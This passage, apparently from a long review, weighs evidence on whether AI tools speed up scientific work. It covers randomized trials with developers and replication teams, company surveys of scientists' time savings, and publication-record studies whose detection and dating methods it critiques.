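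The follow-up trial included ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR estimated that AI reduced task time by 18 percent among the returning developers and 4 percent among the new ones. The table shows the estimates from both trials as task speedups, along with what people had expected.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Task speedup |
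|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast, first trial | 39% less | 1.64 |
| Developers' forecast, first trial | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Developers' belief afterwards, first trial | 20% less | 1.25 |
| Measured, first trial | 19% more (2% to 39% more) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Measured, returning developers, second trial | 18% less (38% less to 9% more) | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Measured, new developers, second trial | 4% less (15% less to 9% more) | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

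Both results from the second trial are consistent with AI making no difference. As the first section described, the trial also lost many of the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI. After tasks were randomly assigned, some developers were less likely to finish those they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest ones, work without AI would look quicker than it was. Developers who used agents often started a second task while the agent worked on the first, and then found it hard to say how long either had taken. A few developers said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they had used AI, so the trial may not have compared times for equally good work.

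METR believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much more. For future trials, it suggests shorter and better-paid experiments, set tasks instead of the developers' own, and assigning each person to work either always or never with AI. But set tasks are less realistic, and developers who are unwilling to do half their tasks without AI are even less likely to give it up completely.

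Software development is a fair stand-in for part of scientific work. Many scientists spend hours a week writing code with the same tools as these developers, and they also have to decide how much of the AI's output to check. But a scientist often writes a short program from scratch for one data set and may have little training as a programmer. Such programs are closer to the small, new projects on which Becker and colleagues expected AI to help. In earlier experiments that they cite, developers given short artificial programming tasks were 21 and 56 percent faster with AI.

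Coding mistakes also have different consequences in science than in software development. In METR's first trial, another developer usually reviewed the code before it became part of the project. A second person may never read the code for a scientific analysis, and a program that runs without an error message can still produce a false result that ends up in a paper.

### Reproducing published results

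Two further trials tested AI help with reproducing a published analysis, a task much closer to everyday research. A researcher runs the original code on the original data and compares the output with the numbers in the paper. Researchers do this when they build on someone else's work, and some journals do it before publication.

For *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) held seven one-day events between February and November 2024 with 288 researchers, from master's students to professors. They randomly assigned the researchers to 103 teams, most of three people or fewer. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a paper in economics, political science or psychology, look for mistakes in its code, and propose two additional tests of its conclusions. They also randomly assigned each team to use no AI,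 to use ChatGPT as it liked, or to let ChatGPT lead. Researchers in the ChatGPT-led teams could not read the paper, data or code themselves.

Of the 33 teams without AI, 94 percent reproduced the results, compared with 91 percent of the 35 teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant, so two teams failed in the first group and three in the second. The assisted teams had no measurable advantage on any outcome, including time, and they found significantly fewer major coding errors. Only 37 percent of the teams led by ChatGPT succeeded, and they took longer.

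AI had little room to save time on the reproduction itself. The organisers had already reproduced the same results with small changes, such as correcting file locations. The original code was written for the statistical programs Stata or R, and ChatGPT at that time could run only Python code by itself. All participants became co-authors however well their team did, so some may not have tried very hard. These conditions do not readily explain why teams with an AI assistant missed more of the serious errors. They may have trusted ChatGPT too much or spent their time on its suggestions instead of the code, but the published comparison cannot show which.

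*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from a small trial of a 2026 agent, using 20 papers from machine learning and the social sciences. Five people with master's degrees in data science each attempted ten papers, five by hand and five with Codex running GPT-5.4, which could work without asking permission at each step. Attempts by hand took 2.11 times as long as those with the agent. The true ratio may be higher, because five of the 25 attempts by hand reached the three-hour limit and none of those with the agent did.

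The agent completed 19 of its 25 attempts with no help beyond being started. In those sessions the researcher could presumably have done something else for much of the time, so the agent may have saved more working time than elapsed time. Participants found it most useful for setting up the software that a paper's code needed, a tedious job that can take an afternoon.

The trials found no speedup in 2024 and a speedup of 2.11 in 2026, but the difference does not measure AI progress alone. The agents were much better by 2026, but the tasks and people also differed. Brodeur and colleagues used papers they knew to be reproducible and let people work in teams. The five participants in the later trial, by Nadgir and colleagues, worked alone, sometimes on papers whose results might not be reproducible. All five also co-wrote the study and knew when they were using the agent. Most importantly, Nadgir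 and colleagues had no independently verified answers, so they could not check whether people did equally good work with the agent. This is a concern because the AI-assisted teams in the 2024 trial looked no worse at reproducing results but had missed errors in the code.

### Trials of research output

None of these trials reported whether AI changed the number of papers scientists write. Wang and colleagues collected their participants' new papers for a year, but only to estimate how much of the text came from LLMs. Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being*, registered a trial that should measure output. They planned to recruit 128 doctoral students and early-career women in economics and follow them for about two years, until June 2028. Half would get a set of AI tools that gives detailed, structured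 feedback on research papers and helps organise the work. The other half would get feedback from a general-purpose AI, and access to the research tools after the trial ended. The main outcomes are the number of papers each person submits and publishes, job satisfaction, and work-life balance.

Both groups will have AI, so the trial can only show whether the special tools add more to a researcher's output than an ordinary chatbot does, not how much AI adds as a whole. This design makes the trial easier to run, since nobody has to give up AI for two years, but it probably also makes the difference between the groups smaller.

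With 64 people in each group, the trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people vary. If early-career economists submit an average of two papers in two years, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the special tools would have to add about three quarters of a paper per person, a rise of more than a third, for the trial to have that chance of detecting the gain. Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla calculated that they would need 786 people to detect a small effect. If the trial finds no difference, the tools could still produce a modest but useful gain in output.

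A shorter trial comes closer to comparing AI with no AI. *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity* (Huang, Long and Pi, 2025) is a registered plan for about 400 economics students to write research proposals in sessions of up to two hours. Everyone would write the first proposal without AI, and the team would randomly assign who could use it for the second. In a third round, the team would also vary who had received AI training, partly to see whether using AI weakens people's own creativity. Experts would grade the proposals, so the trial could compare speed and quality on the same work. The team planned to finish in December 2025, but the registry entry lists no results. Even a clear result would come from students planning research on assigned topics, and a proposal that convinces a grader can still fail when someone collects the data.

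No published trial has timed experienced laboratory scientists on their usual experiments with and without AI, or followed a research project from the first idea to a confirmed result. Nor has any trial measured the discovery rate, and it is doubtful that one could. In a five-year trial of 200 laboratories that each make one important discovery every ten years, with half using AI, each group would make about 50 discoveries if AI had no effect. Luck alone could easily separate the groups by ten or more, so only a rise of well over half would stand out reliably. The tenfold rise that Amodei expects would be obvious even without a trial. Detecting a rise of half or less would require many more laboratories willing to work without AI for years, and METR has had trouble finding developers who will do so for a few hours at a time.

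## The time savings scientists report

Because there are no trials of scientists' ordinary work, most estimates of how much time AI saves them come from their own reports. In 2026 OpenAI and Google, which both sell AI tools, published the two largest studies of this kind. Each company combined a survey with records of how people used its chatbot.

### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT users

In July 2026 OpenAI began a programme that gives academic researchers free access to its most capable models. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed about 580,000 research messages from 1,819 scientists who had joined, in fields from biology to mathematics. The messages came from ordinary chats and from the coding agent Codex. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, puts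 reading and learning at 28 percent and writing and communication at 27 percent.

Of the 1,819 scientists, 68 percent used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, counting anyone who sent at least three messages of that kind. In 71 percent of these messages, they wanted help with a question or idea they supplied, and in 23 percent they wanted ChatGPT to propose a question.

OpenAI also surveyed 251 of the scientists, who estimated that their work would take about 1.9 times as long without AI, at equal quality. This is an estimate of task speedup, but nobody timed the work. The estimate was highest for writing research software, at 2.83, and lowest for managing research, at 1.35. For coming up with ideas it was about 2, according to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*.

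The most common complaint was the time needed to check and correct ChatGPT's answers, which 45.4 percent named as a difficulty. That is not the share of scientists who have to check the answers, as some news reports claimed, because it excludes those who check them and don't mind. It also doesn't measure how many hours checking takes.

Ninety-eight percent of the respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because scientists already expected this when few of them used AI. In a poll of 2,999 researchers and clinicians that the publisher Elsevier ran between December 2023 and February 2024, 95 percent thought AI would speed up the discovery of knowledge, though only 31 percent used it for work (The Decoder, *Generative AI is already firmly anchored in science, according to survey*).

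A more informative question was about an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. About 22 percent of OpenAI's respondents thought AI would cut this to three years or less, and 50 percent expected four to seven years. The second answer led to headlines about discoveries arriving three to six years sooner. It means the discovery would come 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast, whereas Amodei's forecast would turn ten years into one. The answers also concern a single discovery. If every ten-year project took five years, a field would make twice as many discoveries only if it had the people, money and good questions to start the next project straight away.

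Optimism varied by field. In mathematics and statistics, 31 percent expected the ten years to shrink to three or less, compared with 10 percent in engineering. It is plausible that mathematicians would be more optimistic, since they don't have to build anything. But if the respondents were spread evenly over the study's seven fields, each field would have about 36 people, and the gap would be a difference of about eight people.

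### Google's survey of hours saved

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 600 scientists, conducted for Google in collaboration with a research group at MIT. Nearly half used AI every day. On average they reported that it saved them just under seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research.

Some of the time saved may come from tools other than chatbots, because the scientists used specialised models about as much as coding assistants. The team compiled an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models and found that their uses overlapped little with those of LLMs. Scientists used LLMs for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions and data in their own field.

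Google's usage records cover about 15 million interactions with its Gemini models, most of them unrelated to science. The team first used a program to remove private and educational use, then kept only the occupations in which most research takes place. Since many people in those occupations are not scientists, it used a second program to pick out the scientific work. People in scientific occupations used Gemini more than their share of employment would predict. This confirms that scientists use AI a great deal, but the estimate of seven hours saved comes entirely from the survey.

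### Reconciling 1.9 times with seven hours

A speedup of 1.9 sounds much larger than a saving of seven hours, which is less than a fifth of a 40-hour week. The two figures fit together if scientists use AI for only part of their work. The hours saved equal the hours now spent on AI-assisted tasks, multiplied by the speedup minus one:

**7 = hours with AI × (1.9 − 1)**

Dividing 7 by 0.9 gives about 7.8 hours. Suppose an ecologist used to spend almost 15 hours a week on reading, coding and drafting. With AI, the same work takes her just under eight hours, and she uses the seven hours saved to analyse more field data. Over her 40-hour week, that is the speedup of about 1.18 calculated in the first section.

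The amount of AI-assisted work a scientist would need to do each week to save seven hours depends heavily on the speedup. The table shows this amount for different speedups from OpenAI's survey.

| Speedup on AI-assisted tasks | Hours those tasks take with AI | Hours they would take without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 (managing research) | 20.0 | 27.0 |
| 1.9 (overall estimate) | 7.8 | 14.8 |
| 2.83 (research software) | 3.8 | 10.8 |

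Eight hours of AI-assisted work a week is believable for people who mostly use AI to read, write and code, but this is only a plausibility check. The speedup of 1.9 comes from academics who had signed up for free ChatGPT, and the seven hours saved come from a different group, who may have used other tools for other tasks. The check is also easy to pass, because nobody measured the hours of AI-assisted work, and almost any two figures agree if you assume the right number of hours. It would have failed with a speedup of 1.15, however, since saving seven hours would then take about 47 hours of AI-assisted work a week.

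Forgetting to count checking time would inflate both the speedup and the hours saved. Suppose the ecologist estimates that her AI-assisted tasks take 7.8 hours but leaves out two hours spent looking for mistakes in the results. The tasks really take 9.8 hours, so the speedup is 1.5 and she saves five hours, not seven. OpenAI's condition of equal quality should have led people to count this time, but it is easy to overlook when the checking happens days later.

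### Surveys by universities and publishers

Researchers with no AI product to sell have mostly asked different questions. In July and August 2025, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues surveyed 868 scientists who write code (*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, 2025). Those who used AI for programming rated how much they agreed with nine statements, such as that they produced more lines of code with the tool than they would have without it. The ratings show who feels more productive but can't be converted into hours.

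Scientists with little programming experience felt they gained most, as did those who made little use of the usual safeguards, such as testing code or having a colleague review it. The strongest predictor of this perceived gain was how many lines of AI-written code a person usually accepted at once. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientists may judge their productivity by how much code they generate rather than by whether they have confirmed that it works. A more favourable explanation is that beginners really do gain most and that people accept long passages of code because the tool has served them well. A survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

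Many of the same respondents also described a recent task and how they had checked the result. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 of these accounts in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*. In 52.8 percent, the scientist mentioned running the code, while only 3 percent mentioned automated tests and 2 percent a review by another person. Some people probably left out checks they had made, since the survey answers were only a few lines long. Scientists who described more thorough checks were not reliably more confident in their judgment of the code. Their confidence depended more on how much they trusted the tool and themselves.

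This matters for the 2.83 figure in OpenAI's survey because scientists report the largest speedup in coding. A program can run without crashing and still drop a tenth of the data or confuse two units. If scientists checked their code more carefully before they had AI, part of the reported speedup comes from lower quality. No survey has compared how carefully they checked code before and after they had AI.

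Publishers have run larger surveys, mainly about how many researchers use AI. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) cites two. In August 2025, 84 percent of 2,430 researchers told Wiley that they used AI in their work, up from 57 percent a year earlier. In March 2026, nearly half of more than 10,000 researchers told Springer Nature that they often used it to gather information and to edit.

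| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | 251 scientists with free ChatGPT access | Time tasks would take without AI | 1.9 times as long |
| Google, 2026 | More than 600 scientists | Time saved by AI | Nearly 7 hours a week |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 2025 | 868 scientists who program | Agreement with statements about productivity | No estimate of time |
| Springer Nature, 2026 | More than 10,000 researchers | Frequency of AI use | Nearly half often use it to gather information and edit |
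| Wiley, 2025 | 2,430 researchers | Use of AI at work | 84 percent use it |
| Elsevier, 2023–24 | 2,999 researchers and clinicians | Expected effect on discovery | 95 percent expect it to speed up |

Only the two AI companies gave a figure for time saved. The publishers' surveys found that many scientists use AI, so they probably find it useful, but that may be because it makes their work more pleasant rather than faster. The level of use is also uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues cite a nationally representative survey of academic scientists in which 65 percent used AI for research at least some of the time, well below Wiley's 84 percent. The gap may be partly due to differences in the surveys' dates and wording, and to the small number of junior scientists in the representative survey.

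### How far to trust the companies' figures

OpenAI's respondents selected themselves twice, first by applying for a free AI tool and then by answering the survey, which only about one in seven of the scientists in the study did. Scientists who tried ChatGPT once and found it useless would probably not be among them. The 1.9 figure may be a fair estimate for keen users, but there is no reason to apply it to all scientists.

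More seriously, neither company measured how long the work took before, so respondents had to compare the past week with an imagined week without AI. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts that they can do this. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that he told *Nature* that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse. In METR's first trial, developers likewise believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. If scientists overestimated their speedup in the same proportion, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.3 and the seven hours to about two. But those developers were unusually expert in their own projects, so the error could well be smaller for a biologist writing a short script.

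The companies also have an interest in the results. OpenAI paid Liao, Shan and Chatterji, though Chatterji also holds a post at Duke University, and most of the Google study's researchers worked for Google or Google DeepMind. Respondents who had received a valuable tool for free may have wanted to rate it favorably. Still, researchers at AI companies do publish results that are unfavorable to AI tools. O'Brien and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which researchers at Anthropic found that an AI assistant made programmers worse at understanding and debugging code and did not make them significantly more efficient on average. Google's team also reported that checking AI output takes scientists a lot of time.

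To protect privacy, a program sorted the scientists' messages by activity and nobody at OpenAI read them, so no person could check the program's decisions. This sorting can be hard even for people. When O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty independently sorted written accounts of AI use, their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Sorting errors could therefore distort the shares for reading, writing and ideas, but not the 1.9, which came from the survey.

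The best argument for the companies' figures is that two rivals asked different people different questions and both found a substantial saving. But both relied on users' own estimates, so if users generally overestimate their savings, both results are too high. The companies' figures for other workers agree less well. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Saves Workers Nearly An Hour A Day On Average*, an OpenAI survey of 9,000 workers found a saving of 40 to 60 minutes a day, while Anthropic estimated from 100,000 conversations that its model Claude cut the time for a task by 80 percent, a fivefold speedup. At that rate, about an hour of AI-assisted work a week would save a worker 50 minutes a day. That seems very little use for regular users, so the two companies were probably not measuring the same thing.

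Usage records show what people did, so they don't depend on memory. In OpenAI's records, scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to ask for an explanation, a check or a change, and did so more often when the work required more expertise. This suggests that they don't simply accept whatever ChatGPT produces. But message counts don't measure time saved. One request for a program may replace an afternoon's work, while ten messages about a paragraph may take longer than rewriting it by hand. The records also leave out work done away from the screen, including checks made with a pencil or at the bench.

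### What happens to the saved time

If scientists really save those seven hours and spend most of them on research, discoveries should come faster unless something else slows them down. Based on what scientists reported in Google's survey, Codreanu and colleagues found that as computational work gets easier, the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and validation, and more hypotheses are waiting to be tested.

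If the scientists in a laboratory think of twelve hypotheses a year but can test only ten, their backlog grows by two a year. If AI helps them think of twenty, the backlog grows by ten a year, but they still test only ten. They make discoveries faster only if they choose better hypotheses from the longer list. The survey cannot show that AI caused the backlog, because laboratories have always had more ideas than they could test, and one that had lost a grant or a technician would report the same problem. The finding does fit how scientists in both studies used LLMs, which was mostly for reading, writing and code.

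Evidence on whether scientists choose better hypotheses with AI is mixed. When OpenAI asked scientists why AI would speed up discovery, 23 percent of the reasons they gave concerned finding more promising questions, and 52 percent concerned finishing tasks faster. But Google's respondents reported a shift towards safer questions. Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant, has warned that scientists who get their ideas from AI may crowd into the same popular topics. Liao told *Nature* that how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers, and how much influence they have, is still an important open question.

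## Publication records before and after AI adoption

If scientists spend the hours they save on research, they should finish more papers. Publication databases let researchers check this for millions of papers without relying on anyone's estimate, but authors rarely say whether they used AI. In a sample of 12,866 engineering articles, Cokyasar found that only 3.7 percent of those from 2025 disclosed AI writing help, although most researchers told Wiley that year that they used AI. Studies of publication records therefore have to infer AI use from the text.

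### How researchers detect and date AI use

LLMs favour certain words, so the wording of an abstract can indicate whether an LLM helped write it. For *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then compared the two versions to measure how often each word occurs in human and in LLM prose. For each later abstract, a program estimated the share of LLM prose that would best explain its words. The team treated the paper as LLM-assisted if that share was above a threshold such as 10 percent.

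A simpler method counts words that became more common after the release of ChatGPT. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2026), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, started with 65 candidate words and kept the 12 that at least tripled in frequency between 2021 and 2025. They classified a researcher as an AI user if these words made up a larger share of her titles and abstracts after 2022 than before.

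Both methods misclassify people. Scientists who heavily edit an LLM's text escape detection, as do those who use AI only for code. When a paper has five authors, the abstract doesn't show which of them used an LLM. Cokyasar cites evidence that detectors often mistake competent prose by non-native English speakers for machine text. The signs of LLM use also change as the models change. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, searched 2.5 million full papers and found that "delve", the best-known marker word, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025.

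Random errors of this kind make users and non-users look more alike, which makes any real effect look smaller. Errors that depend on how much a person writes are more serious, because each additional paper gives the detector another chance to flag its author. Prolific scientists are therefore more likely to count as AI users even if AI did not increase their output.

After identifying AI users, researchers compare the change in users' output after adoption with the change among similar non-users, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose physicists who adopted ChatGPT went from four papers a year to six, while similar physicists who did not went from four to five. Output rose by a factor of 1.5 among users and 1.25 among non-users, so the estimated output gain is 20 percent (1.5/1.25 = 1.2). Comparing users only with their own past would also count growth that affects everyone. The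 method requires an adoption date, which researchers usually have to infer from the same papers.

### Preprints from 2018 to 2024

Kusumegi and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science and several smaller fields), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). They excluded the core subfields of AI research, which were growing fast for other reasons. They dated each author's adoption of AI to the month of that author's first flagged abstract.

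After that month, users posted 36.2 percent more papers than similar non-users on arXiv, 52.9 percent more on bioRxiv and 59.8 percent more on SSRN. The gap was larger for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43.0, 89.3 and 88.9 percent respectively. It was smaller for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, ranging from 23.7 percent on arXiv to 46.2 percent on SSRN.

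In May 2026, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that the way of dating adoption could produce such a rise by itself. By definition, the month before an author's first flagged paper contains no flagged paper. Months without flags tend to be months with few papers, and the original study used this month as its baseline. When the author returns to her normal output, it looks as if adoption had made her more productive. If papers arrive at random and each has a probability *p* of being flagged, the false rise is:

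**apparent output gain = 1/(1 − p) − 1**

If each paper has a 15 percent chance of being flagged, an author who averages one paper a month will average 0.85 papers in the month before "adoption". Her return to one paper a month then looks like an 18 percent gain.

Renault and colleagues rebuilt the arXiv analysis and found an average rise in output of about 43 percent. They then replaced the LLM detector with flags that could not reveal AI use. Flagging abstracts that contained the ordinary words "data", "paper" or "find" gave a rise of about 45 percent, and flagging papers at random gave about 35 percent. When they applied the LLM detector to the years before ChatGPT, output still seemed to rise by about 12 percent.

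These tests prove that the problem is real, but not that it explains the whole result, because the size of the false rise depends on how many papers are flagged. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* that a fair comparison must randomly flag the same share of papers as their detector did, 14.7 percent. At that rate, authors flagged by the detector had about 13 percent more output after adoption than authors flagged at random. If that figure is comparable with the original 36 percent, more than half of the published gain on arXiv came from the dating method. The team thinks random flags exaggerate the problem, because they also tend to pick out productive authors who used LLMs.

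The reply includes other comparisons in which the depressed baseline is either absent or shared by both groups. In one, the team identified AI users from their 2023 papers and compared their output in the first half of 2024 with their output in the first half of 2022. In another, it compared newly flagged authors with authors who had written the same number of papers that month but had not yet been flagged. Some of the unflagged authors adopted AI later, which should make the estimate too low.

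| Comparison | Apparent output gain | Same comparison before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Original design, arXiv | 36% | 12% (in the rebuilt analysis) |
| Users' output in 2024 against 2022 | 17% to 25% | −1% to 0% |
| Newly flagged authors against those not yet flagged | 7% | About zero |

A gain of 7 to 25 percent is much more believable than one of 36 to 60 percent. It is also consistent with the 18 percent more work that seven saved hours a week would allow, although scientists reported those hours two years later. Kusumegi and colleagues now claim only that the association is positive, not that it has a particular size or that LLMs caused it, because none of these comparisons rules out selection bias. The estimate of 17 to 25 percent also lacks a comparison group, so it may include general growth in the number of preprints.

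### Polished language and the quality of papers

Kusumegi and colleagues also examined whether good prose still helps readers recognise good research. They measured each abstract's complexity by the length of its sentences and words. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex language were more likely to have been published if they showed no signs of LLM use, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted.

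Many good papers take longer than 18 months to get through peer review, so the team repeated the analysis with 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers' scores showed the same reversal. The researchers concluded that complex LLM prose often disguises a weak contribution. But authors who paste in an LLM's text unedited would also have the most complex abstracts, and they might have been careless with the research too. Reviewers may also mark down a paper because it sounds machine-written.

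The reversal means that reviewers can no longer treat sophisticated prose as a sign of careful work, not that LLM-assisted papers were worse on average. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will rely on famous names and universities instead of the writing, which would hurt the outsiders whom LLMs help to write.

### Journal articles in the social sciences

Preprints are not peer reviewed, so a rise in preprints might consist of papers that no journal would accept. Filimonovic and colleagues therefore counted peer-reviewed articles in economics, psychology and other social sciences from 2019 to 2025. They matched 53,709 researchers whose writing showed signs of AI use with the same number of others who had published similar numbers of papers before ChatGPT's release.

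AI users published 19 percent more than the matched group in 2023, 42 percent more in 2024 and 72 percent more in 2025. Other ways of defining users and choosing the comparison group gave 2025 estimates between 52 and 88 percent. The absolute gain is modest, because the researchers had averaged 0.64 articles in 2022 and 72 percent of that is less than half an article a year.

Researchers in countries whose languages differ most from English, such as China and Japan, gained 97 percent in 2025, compared with 57 percent in English-speaking countries. Researchers within seven years of their first publication gained 82 percent, compared with 64 percent for more senior researchers. Men and women gained about equally. Researchers in fields that involve a lot of coding appeared to gain more than those in fields that mainly involve writing, though few people in the sample worked in such fields.

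The team judged quality by each journal's prestige in 2019, so that changes in a journal's standing during the study would not affect the results. The average article appeared in a journal about 1 percent more prestigious in 2024 and 2025, but this improvement disappeared when the team identified AI users only from papers they had written alone. Each author's best journal of the year was 5 percent more prestigious, and their worst was 3 percent less prestigious. Publishing more articles naturally widens the range between an author's best and worst journals, which explained most of the decline in the worst but only part of the improvement in the best.

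The finding by Filimonovic and colleagues is compatible with Kusumegi's, though it seems more encouraging. Filimonovic and colleagues studied only articles that had passed peer review, so weak manuscripts that every journal rejected would not lower their average. Kusumegi and colleagues also included manuscripts that did not pass. LLMs could help good researchers publish more sound articles while helping others submit more poor ones. Journal prestige is also an unreliable guide to the value of a single article.

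The 72 percent figure has a weakness similar to the preprint study's, because authors who publish more articles have more chances to be counted as AI users. In a hypothetical group, no author used a marker word before 2023 or gained anything from AI. Equal numbers publish one, two, three and four articles afterwards, and each article has a 30 percent chance of containing a marker word. An author with one article then has a 30 percent chance of being counted as an AI user, and an author with four has a 76 percent chance. The supposed users would average 2.8 articles and the supposed non-users 2.1, a gap of 37 percent without any effect of AI.

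Filimonovic and colleagues acknowledge that this link may bias their estimate upward. It could also help explain why the gain grew each year. The marker words were most common in 2025, so authors who published a lot that year were especially likely to be classified as users. The team tried many other definitions of an AI user and always found a gain above 50 percent for 2025, but each time they inferred AI use from papers that also counted towards output.

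### The threefold figure and the narrowing of topics

A much larger number comes from a study of AI as a research method, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in January 2026). It examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model trained to recognise AI methods from titles and abstracts identified 310,957 of the papers, or 0.75 percent, as using AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI led their first project, defined as being a paper's last author, after 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 years for those who did not.

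Most of the period covered by the threefold figure predates ChatGPT, and the common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks for analysing images. Chatbots therefore do not explain the figure. A geologist who had an LLM polish her prose would not count as an AI user unless her paper's title or abstract mentioned AI as part of the research.

It also does not show that AI tripled anyone's output. Besides the usual selection bias, scientists who publish more are more likely to have used any given method at least once. If the AI papers, 0.75 percent of the total, were distributed at random, a scientist with 100 papers would have a 53 percent chance of having at least one, against 7 percent for a scientist with ten. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, so selection is a less complete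 explanation, but they say they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

The study's warning about narrower research comes from comparing AI papers with other papers. The team represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how widely batches of papers spread. The spread was 4.63 percent smaller for batches of AI papers than for batches of other papers. This does not mean that science as a whole lost 4.63 percent of its topics. Engagement, measured by how often papers citing the same paper also cited each other, was 22 percent lower for AI papers.

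Hao and colleagues attribute the concentration to scientists applying AI where large data sets already exist. They worry that this draws attention away from questions with little data, such as the origins of natural phenomena. Part of the difference is unsurprising, since papers that share a method also share vocabulary. When fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, even strong concentration among those papers barely changes what science as a whole studies, though the concern becomes more serious as that share grows.

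Newer studies disagree about the consequences. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) likewise reports that papers using AI concentrate on fewer topics and receive more citations, and adds that journals retract them more often. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) reports a more favourable result from over a million papers published from 2004 to 2024. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth on measures that combine novelty and citations. Papers that applied existing AI tools mostly combined known ideas in unusual ways, while those that adapted AI to a problem more often introduced new terms. One of the measures counts citations over ten years, so it can't yet be used for research done with ChatGPT.

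Bekkerman and colleagues found no general narrowing of research topics in the years since ChatGPT's release. The range of topics stayed flat in physics and mathematics and shrank in computer science, where the decline began long before 2022. In biology and medicine, papers seemed to become more alike mainly because journals had added standard passages about licences and authors' roles. Kusumegi and colleagues found that preprint authors who took up LLMs cited 11.9 percent more books, and slightly newer and less famous papers. LLMs may therefore broaden what scientists read, even if machine-learning methods narrow the range of topics they study.

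### Submissions and the load on reviewers

If individual scientists write more papers, the total published should rise, unless they displace papers by others. For example, if a journal prints 100 articles a year and the number by AI users rises from 50 to 60, AI users publish 50 percent more than non-users, but the total stays the same. Cokyasar's engineering data are consistent with this possibility. From 2023 to 2025, marker words appeared 82 percent more often than earlier trends predicted, but the number of published articles stayed within 4 percent of its trend.

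Preprint sites have no such limit, and the number of papers posted to them has risen quickly. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted 230,322 new papers on arXiv from January to August 2026, up 26.8 percent from the same months of 2025. Mathematics listings rose by 33.5 percent. They were 11.9 percent above the level expected from a weighted mix of other fields, which had tracked mathematics closely until the end of 2025. The share of mathematics authors with at least ten papers in eight months more than doubled, from 0.21 to 0.49 percent.

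The timing suggests that AI contributed, but the study did not measure who used it. Researchers in the comparison fields also have AI, so the 11.9 percent shows only how much more output grew in mathematics than in those fields. The paper count also rises whether an author proves a new theorem or splits one result into three papers.

If all 48,727 extra papers went to journals that ask for two reports each, reviewers would have to write nearly 100,000 more reports. None of these studies measured reviewers' hours, although an editorial in *Organization Science*, cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), describes an emerging crisis in peer review. Some reviewers already use LLMs, which wrote or changed up to 17 percent of the text in reviews for AI conferences, according to an estimate cited by Filimonovic and colleagues. If reviewers spend more time rejecting weak papers, they have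 less time for their own research, and sound results may take longer to be published.

### The value of removing a language barrier

Faster writing can still benefit science. A chemist in Hanoi, for example, might never publish a sound result because writing it up in English would take her three weeks. If an LLM cuts that to three days, other chemists can use the result, and she can spend the rest of the time in the laboratory. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed 21.36 million abstracts in *Large language models reshape the language of science* and found that wording changed most among authors working outside English-speaking countries, especially where the local language is very unlike English.

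The quality data support this argument. Social scientists in those countries published in journals that were on average 2.3 percent more prestigious in 2025, while researchers in English-speaking countries saw no clear change. If most of the extra articles had been low-quality, average prestige should have fallen. Similarly, in the randomized trial of AI feedback, revisions clearly increased only among authors outside English-speaking countries.

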